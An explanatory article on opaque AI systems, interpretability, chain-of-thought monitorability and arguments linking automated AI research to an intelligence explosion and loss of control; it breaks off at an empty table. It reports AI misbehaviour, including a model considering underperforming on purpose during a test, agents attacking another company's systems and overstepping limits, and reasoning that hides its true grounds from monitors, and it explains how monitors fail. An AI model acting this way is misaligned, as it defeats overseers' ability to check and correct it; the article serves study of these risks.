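# Opaque AI systems and the risk of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion: the arguments and the replies

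## What are opaque AI systems and intelligence explosions?

An opaque AI system is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose internal mechanisms they cannot explain. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are opaque even to the companies that make them. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress happen in months or less. Some researchers worry that, during an explosion, systems nobody understands would build successors nobody has had time to examine. Others reply that a system can be safe without anyone understanding it, that an explosion is unlikely, or that opacity would slow it down.

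### How training produces an opaque system

Ordinary software behaves as it does because a programmer wrote the instructions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Developers train a language model instead of writing instructions for its behavior.

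Developers train a neural network, in effect a very large formula made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by connection strengths, called weights, and passes on a result. At the start, the weights are close to random and the output is gibberish. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It shifts every weight a little in the better direction and moves on to more text. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size.

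According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, this first stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the weights again, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Nobody writes in a rule of grammar or a method for summarising a contract at any point. Training produces a working system made up of billions or trillions of numbers. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from a colleague, Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener, who chooses the species, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant.

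Training procedures are simple enough that students in a first machine-learning class often write one, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, but the trained network is hard to explain. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process is opaque too, since researchers with full access to the learning mechanism still cannot explain what it does. The two positions are compatible, because researchers can write the rule for a single adjustment on one line without being able to explain the combined effect of a vast number of adjustments.

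A trained network uses two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights stay fixed while people use the model and are the same for every user of a given version. Activations are temporary numbers computed as an input passes through the layers, so different questions produce different activations from the same weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output. Anyone who has the model's files can read both sets of numbers exactly and still not know what those algorithms are.

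An example from arithmetic shows why. On a twelve-hour clock, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. A person adds nine and five to get fourteen, then subtracts twelve. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny network that had learned this kind of wrap-around addition, and found that it converted the numbers into sines and cosines instead. This amounts to treating each number as an angle on a circle. On the clock, nine becomes 270 degrees and five becomes 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y lets a network do this by multiplying and subtracting waves, and whole turns of the circle drop out without a separate step.

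Sharkey and colleagues note that no one had designed that method and that researchers understood it only afterwards. A print-out of the weights would have shown tables of decimals, with no visible circle. Testing would not have distinguished the two methods either, because both give the same answers.

That network did one sum, using mathematics that people already knew, whereas a language model does thousands of different things with the same weights. Its parts do not have separate jobs, and a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Amodei explains that this overlap, which researchers call superposition, lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons, and he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Corporate secrecy is a separate problem. Companies withhold a good deal about their training data and tests, but even a company that published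 everything could not explain its model's weights.

Interpretability research tries to explain opaque AI systems, and mechanistic interpretability looks for the actual computing steps, as in the clock example. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other concrete goal, such as controlling it better. By this practical standard, systems can be more or less opaque.

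### Three kinds of opacity

Philosophers distinguished kinds of opacity before the present argument about AI. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the idea of opacity to Paul Humphreys's writing on computer simulations and summarises Creel's later distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on particular hardware and data. Discussing AI risk requires a somewhat different division, because people in that debate call a network "opaque" when they don't understand its mechanism, its reasoning, or the process that produced it.

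Opacity of mechanism means that nobody can say how the network computes its output. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output.

A model's reasoning is opaque when it does not appear as text. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified it confidently. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the beans. Readers can see which options the second model considered and why it chose the beans.

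Models do not have to write out their reasoning. Amodei describes how a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas can form an internal representation of Texas and then answer "Austin" without ever writing "Texas". Reasoning in the activations alone is called latent reasoning, or sometimes "neuralese", and some experimental designs loop the model's internal state to allow more of it. Monitorability describes how much a reader can still learn about a system. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), following earlier work, defines it as the ability of a monitor, human or machine, to accurately predict a specified property of the system's actions.

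*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways such a monitor can fail when reading written reasoning. The text can omit the relevant information, it can contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or it can state the information plainly and the monitor can still draw the wrong conclusion. Omission is the most serious failure because even a better monitor cannot recover information that the text never contained. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes finer distinctions, describing a chain of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work.

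The development process becomes opaque when the people and organisations involved no longer follow how the next model is made. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. One employee says of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are remarks by individuals, and someone who has stopped reading code may still know what an experiment was for. But people could plausibly lose track of the process even without superhuman AI. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers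 long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns of a growing "oversight gap", partly because researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code needed to spot errors.

These problems are separate, as the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues shows. They want auditors to question research staff about their own projects, without AI help, and to demand deep understanding of a project's design and behaviour. Staff need to know only as much about the model's internals as the rest of the industry does, which is limited. A laboratory could therefore fully pass the audit while its models' mechanisms stayed as opaque as before. The clock network is the opposite case to today's reasoning models, because researchers worked out its mechanism but it produced no written reasoning. A claim that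 AI is becoming more or less opaque therefore means little unless the speaker specifies which kind of opacity they mean.

### Alignment and the methods for checking it

Opacity would matter less if developers could be confident of what training had produced. A model is aligned if it tends to use its abilities as its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues other aims or follows other rules. Neither word implies consciousness or malice. Misalignment can arise because the training signal only approximates the real goal. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but no more accurate.

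Developers have two broad ways to look for such problems. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any chain of thought. Testers pose questions, set tasks, and read the results. White-box methods read or change the numbers inside the model. Most testing is black-box, and it catches many problems, but it is clearly weaker at detecting deceit. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which may give some information but not enough to rely on.

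Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes opaque systems harder to assess because it may change how the model behaves. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its chain of thought that the task might be a "test of aligning" and considered whether to perform badly on purpose. The testers could see this reasoning because the model wrote it down. If it had stayed in the model's activations, they would have had only the model's behaviour to judge by. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

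### Intelligence explosion, recursive self-improvement and loss of control

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

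Good also partly foresaw the opacity. Good thought the first such machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", whose behaviour the paper's theory of the brain could only partly explain. Good wrote of the later machines, which would be designed by machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Present-day writers define the explosion by its speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This version needs only systems good enough at AI research, which could come well before the machine that begins Good's explosion, one that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software improvements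 because a better system can start work on its successor almost at once. Whether this loop would speed up, or peter out as good ideas became harder to find, depends on a model of research growth and on disputed evidence.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The loop need not speed up. If each round yielded less improvement than the one before, it would still be recursive, but it would never explode. Use of the term varies, even within one company. *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and states that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Amodei, in a 2026 statement quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, applies it to AI's growing part in building the next generation, which he describes as already starting at Anthropic and elsewhere. Both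 descriptions can be accurate because they describe different things. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical about the word "self" and asks what exactly is improving, and what signal replaces human judgement about whether a change was an improvement.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a much weaker definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An opaque system partly meets this weaker definition as soon as it is trained, which links opacity to loss of control almost by definition. Under the stricter definition, loss of control means that people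 can no longer correct or stop the systems, and whether opacity leads to that is a question for argument and evidence.

An explosion in the stricter sense could happen under control. Chan and colleagues list loss of control as only one of its dangers. Another is that a state or company might turn a sudden lead in AI into power that nobody else could check, and that danger is greatest if the systems do exactly what their owners tell them. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though in a 1959 version of the idea, quoted by Muehlhauser (2012), he had left open whether the result would be a Utopia.

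People could also lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion. Researchers distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a quick, overt takeover with weaknesses that accumulate slowly until they reach a trigger point. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives an example without a hostile machine, in which a society relies on AI for so long that people lose the skills to manage without it or cannot agree to switch it off. This could happen over decades, even if AI improves no faster than it does now.

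## Why do some researchers link opacity to loss of control?

Researchers who warn of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion have never agreed on one statement of their argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and are among those being warned, complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to". The six premises below combine steps that different writers defend separately.

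### The argument, premise by premise

1. Training produces AI systems whose internal mechanisms nobody knows.
2. Developers therefore cannot fully predict what such a system can do, or verify what it aims at.
3. Such systems do a growing share of AI research, including work on their own successors.
4. As research speeds up, people have less time to check each new system.
5. Flaws that nobody has found pass into successors, which are more capable.
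6. Eventually people can no longer correct or stop the systems.

The first premise is the fact that today's AI systems are opaque. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), compares developing them to gardening, as Amodei does. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had solved the problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. It also reports that a partner at the firm later admitted, when pressed, that the statement was false.

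The second premise is also true today, but the argument depends heavily on the word "fully". Amodei lists snowflakes, economies and brain development among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. Physicists can predict a snowflake's six-fold symmetry but not its exact shape, so ignorance of the details does not rule out useful prediction. AI developers have trouble predicting how systems will behave in situations unlike those in training. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Pachocki adds that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how far what a model learned in training carries over to new circumstances. Aims are harder to check than abilities, because an honest system and a deceitful one can give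 the same answers in a test. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The claim that AI systems do a growing share of AI research is part measurement and part forecast. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. That figure measures effort, which may or may not lead to progress. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once during most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The forecast is that people will drop out of the process. Lermen (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gives a 60% chance of AI research with no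 human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen also cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though they disagreed about when it would happen.

Whether people will have less time for checks depends on companies' choices as well as on how fast the technology moves. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, describes how events could move too fast for people to choose any better than at random. It also gives the reply that AI will probably speed up human participation too. But the AI that people rely on for this may be unreliable. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, outside investigators faced so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI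 agents". OpenAI also slowed its most advanced training after the attack to strengthen security, so a company can still choose to make time for checks.

The explosion argument depends most on its fifth premise, that undetected flaws pass to successors, but this premise has the least direct evidence. A successor trained from scratch does not copy its predecessor's weights, so a flaw can reach it only through something the older system produced, such as code, training data or grades. Grading is the clearest route. Developers reward a model for following their written principles, and Pachocki notes that an AI system usually judges whether it has. If the judge fails to recognise some kinds of bad behaviour, training can reward them.

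A simple calculation shows how much the risk depends on detection. Suppose the first system is sound, each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and a flaw persists until someone finds it. If nobody can find such flaws, the chance that the current system has one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n generations, or 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. If people have a 50% chance of finding and removing an existing flaw in each generation, the chance levels off at about 9%. In general it levels off at p/(p + d), where p is the chance of a new flaw and d the chance of removing an old one. The 5% is invented, and real flaws would not be so regular, but the formula shows how opacity and speed each matter. Opacity lowers d, while speed produces more generations per year and leaves less time to find flaws in each.

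The last premise is a forecast that does not follow from the other five. A flawed, fast-improving and poorly understood system might just be unreliable, and its owners might switch it off. The main versions of the argument differ largely in how they deal with this gap.

### Black boxes and hidden motives

The simplest version of the argument leaves out AI research. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) concerns existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. It argues that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms, whereas AI developers train systems without knowing what mechanisms will result. According to the paper, systems nobody understands are more likely to have consequences nobody wanted, and if those systems are powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic.

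This argument requires neither recursive self-improvement nor AI systems with aims of their own. That makes it easy to accept, but it also supports a weaker conclusion. AI Impacts lists ten arguments and, for eight of them, names people who have discussed them favourably. It names nobody for this one, perhaps because most writers treat opacity as background to some other argument.

Grace and colleagues themselves raise a doubt about the history, since drug development has involved a good deal of trial and error. People have also used and improved living things without understanding them. Bakers worked with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Technology without understanding is therefore less unusual than the argument suggests. But bakers had centuries to learn from their mistakes, and those mistakes did little harm. An intelligence explosion would leave much less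 time to learn, and a powerful system's first serious mistake might do great harm.

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) argues that training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Developers who cannot see the mechanism cannot predict such behaviour, so they struggle to rule it out. They also struggle to demonstrate it. Amodei wrote at the time that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world scenarios, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Laboratory experiments had produced lying, but under somewhat artificial training. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Amodei sympathised with both reactions.

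This account explains well why the two sides were stuck, but opacity by itself justifies only uncertainty about a model's aims. A developer who finds no deceit in a model that nobody can read has learned little about whether the model is honest, but has no evidence that it is dishonest either. Amodei's urgency comes from the timing. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he expected interpretability to need five to ten years to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models. Anthropic had nevertheless set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

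Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which gives automated AI research a larger role. In a passage reproduced in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. He also criticized the more pessimistic writers more harshly. He called the claim that AI will inevitably seek power "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives", and said it rests on the mistaken assumption that the system would be obsessed with a single narrow goal.

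Amodei kept a weaker claim, that models behave in many unexpected ways, and that some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent and some will be destructive. He argued that an intelligent, coherent system that acts on its own and is hard to control is dangerous even if nobody can describe in detail how a disaster would happen. He doubted that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, because companies share training methods and their systems may derive from a handful of base models. The same hidden flaw could then appear in many systems.

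The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calls the single narrow goal a straw man. He cites Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence wanting paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one wanting paperclips alone. Writers use one goal in their examples because it is easier to explain. This answers the point about the number of goals, but not Amodei's other claim, that today's models do not pursue goals in a clean, calculating way at all. Mowshowitz predicts that this will change as systems improve, but his support for the prediction is an analogy with people, who become more nearly optimal in fields they master.

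### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the much stronger conclusion that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default if they build it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that the most likely result was "literally everybody on the planet dying".

Yudkowsky and Soares titled the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted". In their supplement, they illustrate the contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. Developers of a language model know the training procedure and can read every weight, but that knowledge is at the wrong level to explain how the model works. Similarly,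 the laws of physics govern a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. But someone who asks how a differential works needs an explanation of the gears rather than of quantum fields.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one case in which interpretability research succeeded. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. In 2024, researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined which parts of a small model were most active when it made this mistake. Some were parts they had previously associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares guessed that interpretability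 had come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needed to go.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei about more than the pace of interpretability research. Amodei treats opacity as the source of many of the risks and hopes to remove it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is growing a mind at all. Training selects for behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. The book's main analogy is human evolution, which favoured ancestors who left descendants but produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. The supplement grants that reading a system's aims would help, but says it would not automatically let anyone change them. This version of the argument requires AI to become superhuman at some point, but how quickly matters little.

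Critics have focused on the support for these claims. Barnett and colleagues consider the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but fault its evidence. Clara Collier writes in her review, *More Was Possible*, that some premises "aren't fully explained". The inference that most needs support is from "developers do not choose a model's aims directly" to "the aims will probably be disastrous". Many aims may fit the training, but they are not equally likely. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them towards behaviour that people want. This could make tolerable aims much more likely than if aims were drawn at random, although nobody can yet calculate how much more likely.

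### A warning from inside OpenAI

Pachocki comes closest to stating the whole argument from opacity to loss of control in one place, and he helps run the research it describes. Like Amodei, he says people grow AI more than they design it. Most of his essay is about what happens when a model faces unfamiliar situations. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether a system tries to accomplish its task) from value alignment (whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new). He worries more about value alignment in the long run, because more capable systems work in conditions increasingly unlike their training.

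Pachocki describes two ways of training a model to behave well and finds weaknesses in both. Developers can reward the model for acting on stated principles, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents respected a limit on tricking people but overstepped in other ways. Developers can also build on the decent patterns a model has learned from its training text, but later training on very hard tasks can teach it motivated reasoning, in which it finds good-sounding justifications for whatever achieves the goal. Since neither method is dependable, Pachocki thinks checking the result is arguably more important at present than the training methods. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, and he reports that the company can rely on this less and less.

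Pachocki has "a strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI). He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he wants voluntary slowdowns and shared safety standards. OpenAI admits in a companion post, quoted by Kahn, that it does not know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

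Pachocki does not put a probability on losing control, and he considers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He has access to results that outsiders cannot see, so his testimony is valuable but hard to check. Lermen advises readers to consider the context of commercial laboratories' statements. A company that sells AI may gain from being known for building something formidable. It gains less from admitting that its main safety check is getting weaker, so that admission deserves more trust than the essay's forecast.

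As a remedy, Pachocki wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu)'s *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece that sees the American calls for a slowdown as a brake on China, asks how OpenAI would understand the automated researcher it had built. It concedes that scientists have used tools they did not yet understand to learn about the world.

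That concession is important because people can often check a result, such as a mathematical proof, without understanding whoever produced it. A report that the next model has good intentions is much harder to check, and an automated researcher might share the flaws of the systems it examines. For a related reason, Amodei wants developers to keep interpretability tests separate from training, like a hidden exam, so that models do not learn to pass them.

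### From an unusual risk to a large one

Grace and colleagues also raise the most serious logical objection to their own argument. The fact that nobody understands a technology may show that its risks are unusually high, but not how high they are. If a well-understood machine has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and opacity makes a catastrophe a hundred times as likely, the chance is still only one in a hundred thousand. A more powerful system could do more damage, but power alone does not make a catastrophe likely.

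The argument from opacity to loss of control needs a further premise, that the system is competently pursuing a wrong aim. Ordinary faults are scattered and don't resist repair. If a bug in a routing program sends vans in different wrong directions, the dispatcher notices and someone fixes it. For people to lose control, errors have to push in a consistent direction and continue when someone tries to stop them. A system competently pursuing a wrong aim would behave that way, because being corrected or switched off would usually get in the way of that aim.

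AI Impacts lists loss of control as a separate argument, called "competent non-aligned agents". According to this argument, people will build systems that pursue goals autonomously, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to gain the power to achieve them. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives reasons to expect goal-directed systems before listing weaknesses in the case. The reasons are that such systems are economically valuable, that training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and that systems with some tendency to pursue goals will do so more consistently over time.

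Each part of the extra premise can be disputed. AI Impacts replies that AI systems' goals may not be bad for people, and that competence is one of many forms of power. It also points out that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which pursue their own goals more competently than any individual and have not ended human control. But a corporation's decisions still pass through human employees, so the comparison is weaker if AI systems come to work much faster than the people supervising them.

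Wrong aims can also be deliberate. Pachocki expects that someone will train a capable agent to do harm, and that the agent may then go beyond what its operator intended. A gradual loss of control may not require hostile aims at all, because people have lost control once events move too fast to leave them any meaningful choices. Calling that outcome a catastrophe requires the further assumption, also disputable, that a future people do not choose would be a bad one.

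Opacity makes these extra premises harder to test but does not establish them, and a developer who cannot test them cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one before relying on it. Huxiu objects that people may still be able to control a system they cannot interpret, since they choose the data, the training objective and when to stop training. This is logically correct, so loss of control does not follow directly from opacity. But those controls act on the training process, and Pachocki's complaint is that good training results do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Huxiu also accuses him of treating a temporary gap in knowledge as something unknowable in principle, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that people will build such systems before they understand them.

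The philosopher Seth Lazar, a former sceptic about the risk of losing control of AI, wrote that evidence since the release of GPT-4 had shown people like him to be wrong (quoted by Mowshowitz in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, 2026). He still doubts that human extinction is a serious threat, mostly because he believes that humanity is resilient, and he acknowledges that this is a prior conviction and not a technical forecast.

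## Are AI systems getting harder to read and to measure?

Developers cannot explain how a large language model works internally, but they can often read its chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why this is possible. Models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because their architecture limits what they can do without writing, and they struggle to leave information out even when told to. Nine months later Korbak's employer, OpenAI, released GPT-6 Astra, and tests showed that it could do far more without writing and had far more control over what it wrote.

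### How recurrent depth works

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights. Each block brings in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result and passes it to the next block. After the last block, the model generates one new token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first block.

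The number of blocks limits how many steps in a row the model can carry out before it produces a token. Researchers call this limit the model's depth, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). If a problem needs more steps, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in. People can learn something from this text because the model uses it too.

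A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, sends the numbers through the same blocks more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with 22 blocks that came out in July 2026. The output of block 22 goes back into block 1 for a second pass, so the model gets 44 steps of processing from the weights of 22 blocks. Ouro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs through 48 blocks four times, for 192 steps. In some designs, a small trained component sets the number of rounds for each token, so easy tokens can go through fewer rounds.

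A looped model produces no text between loops, so it can do work in its activations that a 22-step model would have had to write down. This is called latent reasoning. The benefit depends on the task. In a 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, extra loops stopped helping on a common-sense test after about eight, but continued to help on mathematics and programming. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, using more computation for each word.

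Sources disagree about how much computation looping saves. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% for the same performance. Raschka's explanation casts doubt on that as a general figure, because running 22 blocks a second time takes about as much computation as running 22 new ones. Looping clearly saves memory, since the computer stores half as many block weights. A September 2026 study called SMELT compared looped and ordinary models that were similar in size and in the computation needed to run them. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less computation to train to the same level.

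A looped model could save more computation if it also wrote less. In an invented example, an ordinary model with 22 blocks writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning, which takes 33,000 block steps. If a looped model needed only 500 tokens at 44 steps each, it would take 22,000 steps, a third less computation, but it would also leave two-thirds less text to read. There is little evidence so far that looping shortens the text. Raschka cites an August 2026 study in which a related design shortened reasoning on mathematics problems, but the effect disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

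### The alarm over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. OpenAI did not officially confirm the report. Raschka thinks the report is very likely correct, but doubts that recurrent depth contributed much to Astra's performance.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted by Hashim, said that, if true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that the design was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face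 in July.

Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the models that might follow it. If one leading company loops a little, its rivals may loop more, until their models do none of their reasoning in text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

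Pachocki replied that "confused reporting" could itself start a race towards models nobody can monitor. He said the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asked developers to report how monitorable their models were. That paper, by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, described such monitoring as promising but possibly fragile. So Pachocki and his critics agree that readable reasoning is worth protecting, but disagree about what is eroding it.

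### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models.

OpenAI measured this with tests from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). After Astra finishes a task, testers ask another model, called the monitor, about what happened. For example, they might add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of false ones it correctly rules out. If the score is the product of these shares, a monitor that catches 80% of real cases and rules out 90% of false ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

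Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap closed, except in a few tests. On some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the patient. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, though monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

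Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models ordinary test questions along with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described a mug on a sunlit desk in its chain of thought and still gave the right answer.

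It could do that because the question did not require written reasoning, and models can now answer a wider range of questions without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on competition mathematics problems without letting them write any steps. It measured difficulty by the time a person would need, and found the level at which each model solved half the problems. That level was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

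The same document contains much better results on alignment. The table gives OpenAI's figures, except for the mathematics result, which is AISI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
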